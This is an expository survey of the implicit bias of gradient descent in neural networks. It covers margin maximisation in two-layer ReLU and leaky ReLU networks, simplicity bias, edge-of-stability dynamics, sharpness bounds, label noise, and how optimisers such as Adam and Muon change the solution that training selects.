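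## Which classifier does a two-layer network choose?

Once a two-layer ReLU network trained with logistic loss has fitted its labels well enough, the direction of its weights converges to a KKT point of the margin problem. For a nonlinear network, this problem can have many KKT points, with different margins and differently shaped decision boundaries (the inputs where the output changes sign), and the theorem does not determine which one training reaches. More precise results exist for infinitely wide networks and for special kinds of data.

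### Infinitely many neurons

In the earlier example with inputs $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$, both with label 1, training ended at a poor KKT point with a single neuron along $(0,1)$, because the only other neuron could not move.

A very wide network has neurons pointing in every direction. Let $p_i$ be the share of example $i$ in the gradient. If a neuron's input and output weights have equal size and its output weight is positive, it grows at a relative rate proportional to

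$$\sum_i p_i\, y_i \max(0,\,\theta\cdot a_i),$$

where $\theta$ is its direction. With equal shares, the rate is 1 along $(0,1)$ and 1.58 along $(3,1)$. Growth is exponential, so neurons near $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$ would eventually overtake the one in the middle, however small a share of the weights they had at first.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, turn this idea into a theorem about the selected function. Append a constant 1 to every input and write the network as

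$$f(a) = \sum_k c_k \max(0,\,\theta_k\cdot a), \qquad \|\theta_k\| = 1 .$$

The variation norm of $f$ is the smallest value of $\sum_k |c_k|$ over all ways of writing $f$ in this form, with any number of neurons. It equals half the representation cost, with biases included.

The theorem states that gradient flow ends at a classifier with the largest margin among all functions of variation norm at most 1. This is a global optimum, even though the training problem is not convex. The assumptions are:

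- the loss has an exponential tail, and the network can fit any labels on the training inputs;
- the initial neurons cover every direction;
- the output is homogeneous of order 2 in each neuron's weights and has a Lipschitz gradient, which is true of the squared ReLU but not of the ReLU;
- the examples' shares in the gradient converge, and so does the distribution of the weights over directions.

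The last assumption is a gap, since Chizat and Bach leave convergence as an open question. For the plain ReLU, they prove only a first step, for a continuous distribution of inputs and under a further assumption that they call arguably too strong. The theorem also doesn't specify how long to train or how many neurons are enough. The coverage assumption matters because neurons that all start with the same weights keep identical weights throughout training, so the network remains equivalent to a single neuron.

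### Training only the output layer

If training leaves the hidden layer at its random starting values, the network is a linear classifier on fixed features, and gradient descent maximises the Euclidean margin in the output weights. In the limit of infinite width, with directions spread evenly over the sphere, the function is an average over directions,

$$f(a) = \operatorname{mean}_\theta\big[\,g(\theta)\max(0,\,\theta\cdot a)\,\big],$$

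and the relevant norm is the smallest possible root mean square of $g$. This is a kernel norm, so the selected classifier is a kernel SVM.

The variation norm sums absolute values, while the kernel norm sums squares. Suppose $g$ is $1/q$ on a fraction $q$ of the directions and zero elsewhere. Its mean absolute value is 1 for every $q$, but its root mean square is $1/\sqrt q$, which is 10 when $q = 0.01$. Concentrating a function on a few neurons therefore doesn't increase the variation norm, but it increases the kernel norm more and more as $q$ shrinks. Consistent with this, Chizat and Bach found that in two dimensions, training both layers gave polygonal boundaries and training only the output layer gave smooth ones.

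They tested whether this matters for prediction with a ReLU network of 1,000 hidden units and inputs with 15 coordinates. The first two coordinates fell in one of nine small discs on a $3\times3$ grid, and each disc had a random class. The other 13 coordinates were noise. Training both layers gave a lower average test error over 20 runs, whether they varied the number of examples or the number of noise coordinates.

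A trained hidden layer can turn its neurons towards the two informative coordinates, whereas noise dominates most random directions in 15 dimensions. The paper's error bounds reflect this difference. Let $R$ bound the length of the inputs, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between the classes after projection onto $r$ informative dimensions. For the variation-norm classifier, the main term grows roughly like $(R/\Delta)^{(r+3)/2}/\sqrt n$, so the exponent of $R/\Delta$ is about 2.5 in this experiment. For the kernel classifier, the same bound holds only with $r$ equal to the full dimension, which raises the exponent to about 9. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the kernel classifier must do worse, though it did do worse in the experiment.

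Training must change the hidden neurons' directions for this to work in high dimensions. If it changes only the neurons' sizes, the infinite-width limit still maximises the variation-norm margin, but the number of neurons needed to approximate that limit can be exponential in the dimension.

As with diagonal networks, a large initialisation delays the final bias. When Chizat and Bach started a network with weights of standard deviation 40, it first approached the maximum-margin classifier of its tangent kernel and only later the variation-norm one. *Analysis of Gradient Descent on Wide Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Chizat, 2021) still listed the speed of convergence and the number of neurons needed as open questions.

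### Symmetric data and a linear boundary

For networks of ordinary width, the most complete results concern the leaky ReLU, $\phi(z) = \max(z, \gamma z)$ with a slope $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies linearly separable data that are symmetric, meaning that for every input $a$ with label $y$, they also contain $-a$ with label $-y$.

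On such data, every network with the largest possible margin computes a linear function. To see why a linear function can always match the best margin, take any network $f$ and replace each neuron $(v, w)$ with two neurons, $(v,w)/\sqrt2$ and $(-v,-w)/\sqrt2$. The sum of squared weights stays the same, and the new network computes

$$\tfrac12\big(f(a) - f(-a)\big) = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\sum_k v_k\, w_k\cdot a,$$

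because $\phi(z) - \phi(-z) = (1+\gamma)z$. This function is linear. Its signed output on each example is the average of the old outputs on that example and its mirror image, so the smallest one cannot fall.

The KKT theorem alone does not show that training finds this classifier, since Lyu and colleagues give a symmetric data set with a KKT direction whose margin is smaller. They therefore follow the whole path from a small initialisation. While the outputs are negligible, symmetry makes each neuron's equations linear:

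$$\dot w = v\,\mu, \qquad \dot v = w\cdot\mu, \qquad \mu \propto \sum_i y_i a_i .$$

If $u$ is the component of $w$ along $\mu$, then $u + v$ grows exponentially while $u - v$ decays. Each neuron therefore lines up with $\mu$ or $-\mu$, depending on the initial sign of $u + v$. This is the early alignment seen in regression, with only two possible directions. After that, the network behaves like one with two neurons, which gradually turn from $\pm\mu$ to the maximum-margin direction and its opposite.

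The argument needs at least one neuron of each kind. With $m$ neurons and random initial weights, this happens with probability $1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$, which is 99.8% for ten neurons. The theorem also requires a sufficiently small initialisation, with no explicit bound on its size, and some regularity conditions on the data and the flow.

### Three points that spoil the margin

Without symmetry, a small change to the data can make the result fail. Lyu and colleagues show that adding three suitable points to any linearly separable data set makes gradient flow from a small initialisation converge, with high probability, to a linear boundary that does not maximise the margin.

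One data set of this form has a single example with label $-1$, at $(0,-1)$, and the three added points, at $(0,10)$, $(1,0.1)$ and $(-1,0.1)$, all with label 1. Let $\gamma = 0.5$. The distant point $(0,10)$ dominates the early gradient, so neurons with positive output weights turn upwards and grow fastest. In the end, the network behaves like a single neuron along $(0,1)$, and its decision boundary is the horizontal axis.

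A network with a bent boundary does much better. For an input $(s,t)$, consider

$$f(s,t) = 1.6\,\phi(s) + 1.6\,\phi(-s) + 2\,\phi(t),$$

whose boundary is $t = -0.8|s|$.

| Classifier | Squared weights for signed outputs of at least 1 | Distance from boundary to nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron along $(0,1)$ | 20 | 0.10 |
| Three neurons, bent boundary | 10.4 | 0.70 |

Training still finds the best straight line here, and its margin is poor only compared with the nonlinear classifiers the network could have represented. Once all growing neurons point upwards, both nearby points activate all of them and the points' sideways pulls cancel, so nothing splits the neurons into the separate groups that a bent boundary requires.

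### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, replace symmetry with a condition that random inputs satisfy in very high dimensions. They fix the output weights at $\pm1/\sqrt m$ and train the hidden layer. When all inputs have the same length, the condition is

$$\|a_i\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{3n}{\gamma^3}\,\max_{i\ne j}|a_i\cdot a_j| .$$

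For Gaussian inputs, the dimension $d$ must grow somewhat faster than $n^2$, and the constants are large. With 100 examples and $\gamma = 0.5$, the squared length must be 2,400 times the largest inner product. Squared lengths are about $d$ and typical inner products are about $\sqrt d$, so $d$ has to exceed about 5.8 million.

Under this condition, gradient flow reaches zero loss from any initialisation, and the margin problem has only one KKT point, which is its global optimum. Every training example is a support vector at this point. The KKT conditions explain why. They make each neuron's weights a sum over examples,

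$$w_k = v_k\sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\,\phi'_{ik}\,a_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $\phi'_{ik}$ is the slope of neuron $k$ on example $i$. Frei and colleagues first show that no $\lambda_i$ exceeds $3/(2\gamma^2\|a_i\|^2)$, because a larger one would push the output on its own example above 1, and an example with a positive $\lambda_i$ must have signed output exactly 1.

Suppose some example had $\lambda_i = 0$. Its output would then come only from its small inner products with the other examples. The bound on the multipliers and the orthogonality condition together limit the size of this output to $\gamma/2$. But the margin constraint requires at least 1, so every $\lambda_i$ must be positive, which means every example contributes to the weights.

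Each example's own term dominates its inner product with $w_k$, so all neurons with a positive output weight have slope 1 on the positive examples and $\gamma$ on the negative ones. The formula then gives these neurons the same weight vector. The neurons with negative output weights likewise share one vector, so the hidden weight matrix has rank at most 2.

The network now computes $\phi(p\cdot a) - \phi(q\cdot a)$ for two vectors $p$ and $q$. Since the leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, this is positive exactly when $(p - q)\cdot a > 0$, so the boundary is linear too. The direction $p - q$ need not have the largest margin among linear classifiers, but with equally many neurons of each sign, its margin is at least $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the largest, or 55% of it for $\gamma = 0.1$.

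### Finite steps, and ReLU instead of leaky ReLU

Exact rank is a poor measure at finite times, because small remnants of the initial weights keep it high. The stable rank, $\|W\|_F^2/\|W\|_2^2$, where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value, is barely affected by them. For a smoothed leaky ReLU and a small initialisation, Frei and colleagues prove that a single step of gradient descent brings the stable rank below a constant bound, and that it stays below that bound. This first step moves every neuron strongly along $\sum_i y_i a_i$ or its opposite.

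In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) study gradient descent without smoothing the activation. They assume nearly orthogonal data, a small step size and a small random initialisation, and they again fix the output weights. For the leaky ReLU, the neurons of each output sign form a weight matrix whose stable rank tends to 1, at a rate of order $1/\log t$. For the ReLU, they prove only that the stable rank stays below a constant. In both cases, all training examples end up with the same normalised margin. They obtain the KKT conditions only for the leaky ReLU, and only by assuming that the direction of the weights converges.

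For exactly orthogonal data, they show that the stable rank for the ReLU is about 2. This is because a ReLU neuron starts out active on a random half of the examples of its class and, with orthogonal inputs, never gets a gradient from the other half. If $N$ examples each contribute a vector of length 1, a neuron's squared length is about $N/2$. The part that all neurons share is half the sum of the $N$ vectors, with squared length $N/4$, so the ratio is 2. A leaky ReLU neuron gets a gradient from every example and soon responds positively to all the examples of its class, so only the shared part keeps growing.

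Initialisation matters more on real images. Frei and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units on CIFAR-10, whose images are not nearly orthogonal to one another. The stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps with a standard initialisation, but it dropped to 3.25 when the initial weights were 50 times smaller. Training and test accuracy barely differed between the two runs, so low rank does not seem to explain why this network predicted well.

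### Nonlinear boundaries at finite width

Frei and colleagues conjecture that the boundary may not stay linear when ReLU replaces leaky ReLU. The answer is clear for orthogonally separable data, in which inputs from the same class have positive inner products and inputs from different classes have zero or negative ones. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* studies this case for a small random initialisation.

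This 2025 paper shows that early alignment separates the classes, so that each growing neuron responds to only one class. The neurons for each class then train as a separate linear network and converge to the direction that maximises the smallest inner product with that class's examples. The resulting classifier is piecewise linear. Lyu and colleagues note that every KKT direction has the largest margin on such data, so the margin is the same whichever one training reaches.

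*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) studies data that are not linearly separable, but only for one very small model. It gives conditions on the initialisation and step size under which gradient descent enters a cone of weights and stays there, and proves convergence to a particular KKT direction. For one-dimensional inputs, Vardi cites a result that two-layer ReLU networks are biased towards functions with few linear pieces.

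### Does a preference for simple classifiers help?

Frei and colleagues give one distribution where the linear boundary helps and another where it performs very badly. In the first, each input is $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise, where $y$ is the label and $\mu$ is a fixed vector. A linear classifier is optimal for this distribution, and related networks achieve the best possible error rate up to constants.

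The second is an XOR problem. The inputs cluster around $\pm\mu_1$ with label 1 and around $\pm\mu_2$ with label $-1$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular and equally long. Every linear classifier has a test error of 50%, but gradient flow still converges to a linear boundary from every initialisation if the dimension is high enough for the inputs to be nearly orthogonal.

The selected classifier can fail in this way even when the training set contains enough information to classify new inputs correctly, despite the high dimension. Suppose the cluster centres have length $d^\beta$ with $\beta$ between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$. Two inputs from the same cluster then have an inner product of about $d^{2\beta}$, which exceeds the noise of order $\sqrt d$ when $d$ is large. Copying the label of the training example that has the largest inner product with a new input would therefore classify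 almost every new input correctly, provided that the training set includes all four clusters.

The empirical case that simplicity bias is harmful comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), which measures a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes with that feature alone. In one experiment, networks with a single hidden layer of 2,000 units received one simple feature and 249 more complex ones. The networks still ranked test examples perfectly (an AUC of 1.0) when all the complex features were randomised, but randomising the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, which is chance level. Four deep convolutional architectures showed the same extreme preference, relying on the digit in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph.

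Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove that a two-layer network trained on linearly separable data depends mainly on the one direction that separates the classes linearly, even if any number of more complex features would allow a much more robust classifier. They also find that networks trained on Imagenette and on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds are correlated with the type of bird, depend on a low-dimensional projection of their inputs.

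The two sides partly disagree about what counts as success. If the simple feature is as reliable on new data as it was in training, a classifier that ignores everything else loses little accuracy. But if that feature becomes noisy or stops predicting the label, accuracy suffers because the network has learned no other feature to rely on. Morwani and colleagues therefore train several models in succession, each on features that the earlier ones did not use, and find that the combined classifier is significantly more robust to Gaussian noise.

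## How do step size, noise and the choice of optimiser change the selected solution?

On least squares, gradient descent reaches the fit nearest its starting point at any step size for which it converges. For models built from products of weights, most exact results concern gradient flow, which has no step size. Practitioners take large steps on random batches, often with other optimisers, and each of these choices can change the solution that training reaches.

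### Why large steps rule out sharp fits

The one-dimensional loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$ has curvature $\lambda$ and its minimum at $\theta = 0$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so $\theta$ shrinks towards the minimum only if $\eta\lambda < 2$. With $\lambda = 10$, a step size of 0.15 halves $\theta$ and flips its sign at each step. A step size of 0.25 multiplies $\theta$ by $-1.5$ each time, and training diverges.

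Near a minimum, a smooth loss is approximately quadratic, and the same rule applies along each principal direction of curvature. The largest curvature at a point is its sharpness. If a fit has sharpness above $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, almost every small displacement from it grows, so gradient descent cannot settle there. In least squares, all fits have the same sharpness, so gradient descent with a given step size can settle at all of them or none, whereas in a product model the sharpness differs between fits and the step size can exclude some of them.

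The loss $(uv - 1)^2$ gives a simple example of how step size changes the selected solution. Its sharpness at a fit is $2(u^2 + v^2)$, which is lowest, at 4, for the balanced fits $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Gradient flow conserves $u^2 - v^2$, so from $(2, 0.6)$ it ends at about $(1.97, 0.51)$, where the sharpness is 8.3. Gradient descent with $\eta = 0.25$ is unstable there because the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta = 8$. From the same start, it oscillates across the curve $uv = 1$. The loss rises from 0.040 to 0.061 in five steps before it falls, and gradient descent ends at about $(1.85, 0.54)$, where the sharpness is 7.4.

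Finite steps bring the two factors closer to balance by shrinking $u^2 - v^2$, and they shrink it more when the error is larger.

### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent typically brings neural networks to a state where the sharpness hovers just above $2/\eta$. The loss then goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

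Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2024), in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, explain the recovery with a valley whose floor has varying sharpness. Let $h$ be the displacement from the floor and $\lambda$ the sharpness at the nearest point on it. If the loss is constant along the floor, one step gives approximately

$$h \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,h, \qquad \text{floor position} \leftarrow \text{floor position} - \frac{\eta h^2}{2}\nabla\lambda .$$

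While $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the oscillation $h$ grows. The second equation is gradient descent on the sharpness with a step proportional to $h^2$, so larger oscillations move the weights faster towards flatter regions. Once $\lambda$ falls below $2/\eta$, the oscillations shrink. The same mechanism causes the drift described earlier for normalised networks with weight decay.

The mechanism only works in a valley that becomes flatter in some direction. A quadratic has constant sharpness, so large steps make training diverge. Min and colleagues also consider logistic regression on two inputs of equal length with opposite labels. If the angle between the inputs is below 90 degrees, large steps cause growing oscillations before training converges. Gradient descent converges without these oscillations, for any step size, if the inputs point in opposite directions.

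### From an upper limit to the flattest fit

A constant step size imposes only an upper limit on sharpness. In the example, training stopped at 7.4, far above the minimum of 4. Josz (2026), in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, shows how to reach the minimum. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so every step has a prescribed length $\eta_k$ even when the loss is almost zero. For $(uv-1)^2$, each step multiplies $u^2 - v^2$ by

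$$1 - \frac{\eta_k^2}{u^2 + v^2} .$$

The imbalance therefore tends to zero if the step lengths shrink slowly enough that the sum of their squares is infinite. Josz proves that, from almost every starting point, the method converges to $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$ when $\eta_k$ is a small constant times $k^{-1/\gamma}$ with $\gamma \ge 2$. Faster decay can stop the imbalance from reaching zero, while slower decay makes the loss fall later. The general theorem uses functions that do not increase along gradient flow. A conserved quantity is a natural candidate because the errors from finite steps can make it shrink steadily.

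Normalising the gradient has no such effect in linear regression. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) prove in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* that normalised and clipped gradient descent reach the same solution as ordinary gradient descent. Both methods rescale the gradient without changing its direction, so the path stays in the span of the inputs.

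In larger factorisations, "flat" and "balanced" are no longer the same. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derive the exact sharpness at every minimum of $\|M - W_N\cdots W_1\|_F^2$, provided that no layer is too narrow to fit $M$. For two layers it is

$$2\left(\sigma_{\max}(W_2)^2 + \sigma_{\max}(W_1)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. A fit is as flat as possible exactly when both layers have the largest singular value $\sqrt{\sigma_{\max}(M)}$. The smaller singular values may remain unbalanced. For $M = \operatorname{diag}(11, 2, 1)$, the factors $\operatorname{diag}(\sqrt{11}, \tfrac23, 1)$ and $\operatorname{diag}(\sqrt{11}, 3, 1)$ reach the minimum sharpness of 44, although their second entries differ by a factor of 4.5. Another measure of flatness, a scaled sum of all the curvatures, is smallest only at balanced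 fits, so a claim that training prefers flat fits needs to name its measure.

At depth $N$, the lowest possible sharpness is $2N\sigma_{\max}(M)^{2-2/N}$. With $\sigma_{\max}(M) = 11$, no fit is stable for steps above 0.045 at depth 2 or above 0.014 at depth 3. Kamber and Parhi also started a three-layer factorisation within $10^{-12}$ of a chosen minimum. Gradient descent returned to that minimum when the step size was at most $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpness there. With larger steps it escaped and usually converged to another minimum. All these minima represent the same matrix $M$, so the step size here changes which weights are selected but not the predictions.

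### A limit on bends in ReLU regression

Mulayoff and colleagues showed in 2021 that excluding sharp fits can also exclude some functions in two-layer ReLU networks with one input. Their argument starts from a general lower bound on sharpness. Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error. At zero error, the curvature along a unit direction $z$ is the average of $(z\cdot\nabla f(x_i))^2$ over the examples, which is at least the square of the average of $z\cdot\nabla f(x_i)$. Taking $z$ along the average gradient shows that the sharpness is at least that gradient's squared length.

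Take the network $f(x) = c + \sum_k v_k\max(0, w_kx + b_k)$, and a neuron with its kink at $\tau$ that is active to the right of it. Let $P$ be the share of examples on which it is active, and $m$ the mean of those inputs. Its three weights contribute

$$w^2P^2(m-\tau)^2 + v^2P^2(1 + m^2) \ \ge\ 2|vw|\,P^2(m-\tau)\sqrt{1+m^2}$$

to the squared length, and the output bias $c$ contributes 1. Write $\rho(\tau)$ for the factor that multiplies $2|vw|$, or for its mirror image on the left if that is smaller. A stable fit has sharpness at most $2/\eta$, so

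$$\sum_k |v_kw_k|\,\rho(\tau_k) \ \le\ \frac1\eta - \frac12,$$

provided that no kink lies exactly on a training input. The number $|v_kw_k|$ is the change of slope at kink $k$. A large step size therefore limits the weighted total change of slope, whatever the initialisation scale.

If the inputs are evenly spread over $[-1,1]$, $\rho$ is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.0002 at $\tau = 0.9$, so the bound hardly restricts bends near the edge of the data. Further inside the range, it can rule out functions that fit noise. For example, take 100 evenly spaced points whose targets are independent noise with standard deviation 0.1. A function that passes through all of them by bending next to each point has a weighted total of about 36, so gradient descent with a step size above about 0.028 cannot settle on such a fit. Kamber and Parhi note that later work extends the result to several inputs and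 to minima that do not fit the data exactly.

### Full-batch steps on diagonal networks

Finite steps have seemingly contradictory effects on diagonal linear networks. Pesme and colleagues (2021) found that stochastic gradients favour sparse fits. Nacson and colleagues (2022) found that large steps can also favour them when the inputs do not have mean zero, but Even and colleagues (2023) found that large full-batch steps can hinder sparsity. The update rule explains how all three findings can be true.

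In the two-layer network $x_j = w_{+,j}^2 - w_{-,j}^2$, with $g_j$ again the derivative of the loss with respect to $x_j$, one gradient step multiplies $w_{+,j}$ by $1 - 2\eta g_j$ and $w_{-,j}$ by $1 + 2\eta g_j$, so

$$w_{+,j}w_{-,j} \ \leftarrow\ (1 - 4\eta^2g_j^2)\,w_{+,j}w_{-,j} .$$

Gradient flow keeps this product at $\alpha^2$, which appears in the regulariser $Q_\alpha$. Finite steps shrink it separately for each coefficient. The ratio of the two weights evolves as it does under gradient flow, apart from a correction of order $\eta^3g_j^3$ per step. The endpoint therefore approximately minimises $Q_\alpha$ with $\alpha^2$ replaced by a smaller $\alpha_j^2$ for each coefficient. When these values are small, the penalty on coefficient $j$ is about $\log(1/\alpha_j^2)$ times its size.

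If all the $\alpha_j$ shrink equally, the effect is the same as using a smaller initialisation, and the fit becomes sparser. If the $\alpha_j$ shrink most for the coefficients with the largest gradients, training increases the penalty on the coefficients it should use.

In the running example $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, the finite step size is harmful because it moves the solution farther from the sparse fit $(0, 2.5)$. For $\alpha^2 = 0.01$, gradient flow ends at $(0.155, 2.422)$, but gradient descent with $\eta = 0.02$ ends at about $(0.189, 2.406)$. The gradient on $x_2$ is always twice that on $x_1$, so the product for $x_2$ falls from 0.01 to 0.003, while the product for $x_1$ falls only to 0.0076.

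In the earlier sparse-regression problem, five coefficients equal $1/\sqrt5$ and the rest are zero. The following is the expected squared gradient at the first step from $x = 0$, with the loss averaged over 100 noise-free examples.

| Inputs and batch | On the five true coefficients | On the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean zero, full batch | 0.21 | 0.01 | 21 |
| Mean one, full batch | 7.3 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
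| Mean zero, one example at a time | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Full-batch steps on centred inputs mainly shrink the $\alpha_j$ of the true coefficients, which matches the finding of Even and colleagues. A single example's random input entries do not average out, so every coefficient gets a gradient of similar size. Stochastic steps therefore shrink all $\alpha_j$ at similar rates, and for longer when the loss falls slowly. A shared mean in the inputs also spreads the gradient over all coefficients, even with a full batch. These numbers describe only the first step, but they show why assumptions about centring and batches matter.

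Nacson and colleagues used a stability argument instead. Let $\mu_j$ be the average of input entry $j$ over the training set. The average-gradient bound from the ReLU network gives a sharpness of at least $4\sum_j\mu_j^2|x_j|$, so a stable fit must satisfy

$$\sum_j \mu_j^2\,|x_j| \le \frac{1}{2\eta} .$$

If every input entry has mean 1, a step size of 0.2 allows only fits whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most 2.5, even when the initialisation is large enough for gradient flow to stay in the kernel regime. If the inputs have mean zero, the left side of the bound is zero, so it rules out no fits.

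Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove that, at every depth, gradient descent converges to the fit that gradient flow's regulariser would select from a slightly different initialisation. Their bound on this shift is proportional to the largest step size. Earlier arguments that treated gradient descent as an approximation to gradient flow required exponentially small steps or gave exponentially large errors. In the version with non-negative coefficients, the shift always makes the effective initialisation smaller. They also prove that the loss under SGD tends to zero with probability one.

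The theorem's step-size condition allows each weight to change by at most a fraction $1/(2L)$ per step at depth $L$. The run with $\eta = 0.02$ violates this condition on its first step, which raises one weight by 40%. The theorem therefore does not cover training at the edge of stability, although the paper's experiments suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary.

### Noise in the labels

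Mini-batch noise disappears once every example has zero error, but adding fresh noise to the targets at each step keeps the updates noisy. HaoChen and colleagues showed in 2020 that SGD with this label noise can recover a sparse vector from an arbitrary initialisation, while ordinary gradient descent or SGD with Gaussian noise finds dense fits.

Suppose the model fits the data and each step adds $\delta$ or $-\delta$ at random to the target of the chosen example $i$. The gradient on coefficient $j$ is then $\pm\delta a_{ij}$, and the step multiplies $w_{+,j}w_{-,j}$ by $1 - 4\eta^2\delta^2a_{ij}^2$. This product keeps shrinking as training continues, so the effect of the starting weights eventually vanishes, but slowly. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.1$ and inputs of size 1, halving the product takes about 170,000 steps.

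The shrinkage rate depends on the size of the inputs, so in the long run coefficient $j$ incurs a penalty per unit of its absolute value that is proportional to the average of $a_{ij}^2$. If all input entries have the same scale, as in standard Gaussian data, the selected fit minimises the ordinary $\ell_1$ norm. In the running example, the penalties per unit are 1 and 4. The fits $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 2.5)$ are both sparse but use different inputs, and their total penalties are 5 and 10. Label noise therefore slowly drives the weights towards $(5,0)$, whereas gradient flow from a tiny initialisation ends near $(0,2.5)$.

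The sharpness is also lower at $(5,0)$, where it is 20, than at $(0, 2.5)$, where it is 40. Even without noise, gradient descent with a step size above 0.05 could not settle at $(0, 2.5)$.

Gaussian noise added to the weights disturbs every weight equally, whereas label noise disturbs each weight in proportion to its size and so leaves weights near zero almost undisturbed.

### Steepest descent in other norms

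Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Steepest descent does the same for any chosen norm. With the $\ell_1$ norm, it is coordinate descent. With the maximum-coordinate norm, which measures a vector by its largest absolute entry, it is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient.

Gunasekar and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers with exponential loss on separable data, steepest descent maximises the margin in its own norm, from any start and with suitably bounded steps. The continuous-time version has a short proof. Let $w$ move at speed 1 in the chosen norm, and let $w^*$ have norm 1 and the largest possible margin $\gamma$. Moving along $w^*$ would lower the loss $\ell$ at the rate

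$$\sum_i e^{-m_i}\,y_i\,a_i\cdot w^* \ \ge\ \gamma\,\ell .$$

Suppose a linear model with weights $w$ has exponential loss $\ell = \sum_i e^{-m_i}$, where $m_i$ is its output on example $i$ multiplied by the label $\pm 1$. Let $\gamma > 0$ be the largest value that the smallest $m_i$ can take when $w$ has norm 1. Moving $w$ at unit speed in the direction that achieves $\gamma$ makes $\log(1/\ell)$ grow at a rate of at least $\gamma$. Steepest descent at unit speed lowers the loss at least as fast, while the norm of $w$ grows at a rate of at most 1. No single term $e^{-m_i}$ exceeds $\ell$, so the smallest $m_i$ is at least $\log(1/\ell)$. The smallest $m_i$ divided by the norm of $w$ therefore tends to $\gamma$, since it cannot exceed $\gamma$.

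For a single example with input $(1,2)$ and label 1, three norms give three classifiers.

| Norm | Algorithm | Limiting direction |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | coordinate descent | $(0,1)$ |
| Euclidean | gradient descent | $(1,2)$ |
| Maximum coordinate | sign descent | $(1,1)$ |

With squared loss there is no such general rule. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm on the inputs $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,2,0)$ with targets 1 and 10. The solution it reached depended on the step size, and even in the limit of infinitesimal steps it was not the fit with the smallest norm. The least-squares proof for gradient descent works because the total displacement is a weighted sum of inputs. Here each update is a nonlinear function of such a sum, and the total of the updates need not have that form.

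### Adam and AdaGrad

The optimiser Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or $-1$, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Ghane and colleagues cite a proof that, on separable data, Adam converges to the direction of largest margin in the maximum-coordinate norm, provided that this direction is unique.

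Implementations of Adam also add a small constant to the divisor, often $10^{-8}$, to prevent division by zero. Once the gradients are far below this constant, it dominates the divisor and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. With infinite training, Adam then converges to the Euclidean solution, although a run that stops at an ordinary loss may end before the gradients become that small.

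AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that this sum stays finite under exponential loss. The divisors therefore converge to values that depend on early training, and AdaGrad eventually behaves like gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of the coordinates. As a result, its limiting classifier can depend on the starting point and the step size, even under exponential loss.

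Ghane and colleagues observed that, in linear regression, the endpoint of a simplified Adam-like update also depends on the step size. They prove that, under smoothness and convexity conditions, the distance between this endpoint and gradient descent's is at most a constant times the distance gradient descent moves from its starting point. Starting close to a fit, as in fine-tuning, therefore limits how much the choice of optimiser can change the solution.

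### When Muon's bias helps or hurts

Muon treats each layer's gradient as a matrix. Its idealised form, called spectral gradient descent, keeps the gradient's singular vectors but sets every nonzero singular value to 1. This gives the steepest direction in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. For linear classifiers, it therefore maximises the smallest output for a given spectral norm of the weights.

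Many matrices can share that maximum, so the margin alone may not determine the classifier. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) identifies the selected direction for one kind of data. Each input is a $d\times d$ matrix that contains a low-rank signal $S$, multiplied by the true label, and a rank-one pattern $\lambda u_iv_i^\top$ unique to the example. Some training labels are wrong, and the classifier can memorise these labels by using the unique patterns, called shortcuts. The shortcuts either all share one right singular direction (collapsed) or point in many random directions (dispersed).

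Changing only this geometry reversed which method predicted better. In one experiment with 100 examples, 45% wrong labels and $\lambda = 125$, both methods fitted every training label. Spectral descent made almost no test errors when the shortcuts were collapsed, while gradient descent was close to chance. Gradient descent was substantially better than spectral descent when the shortcuts were dispersed.

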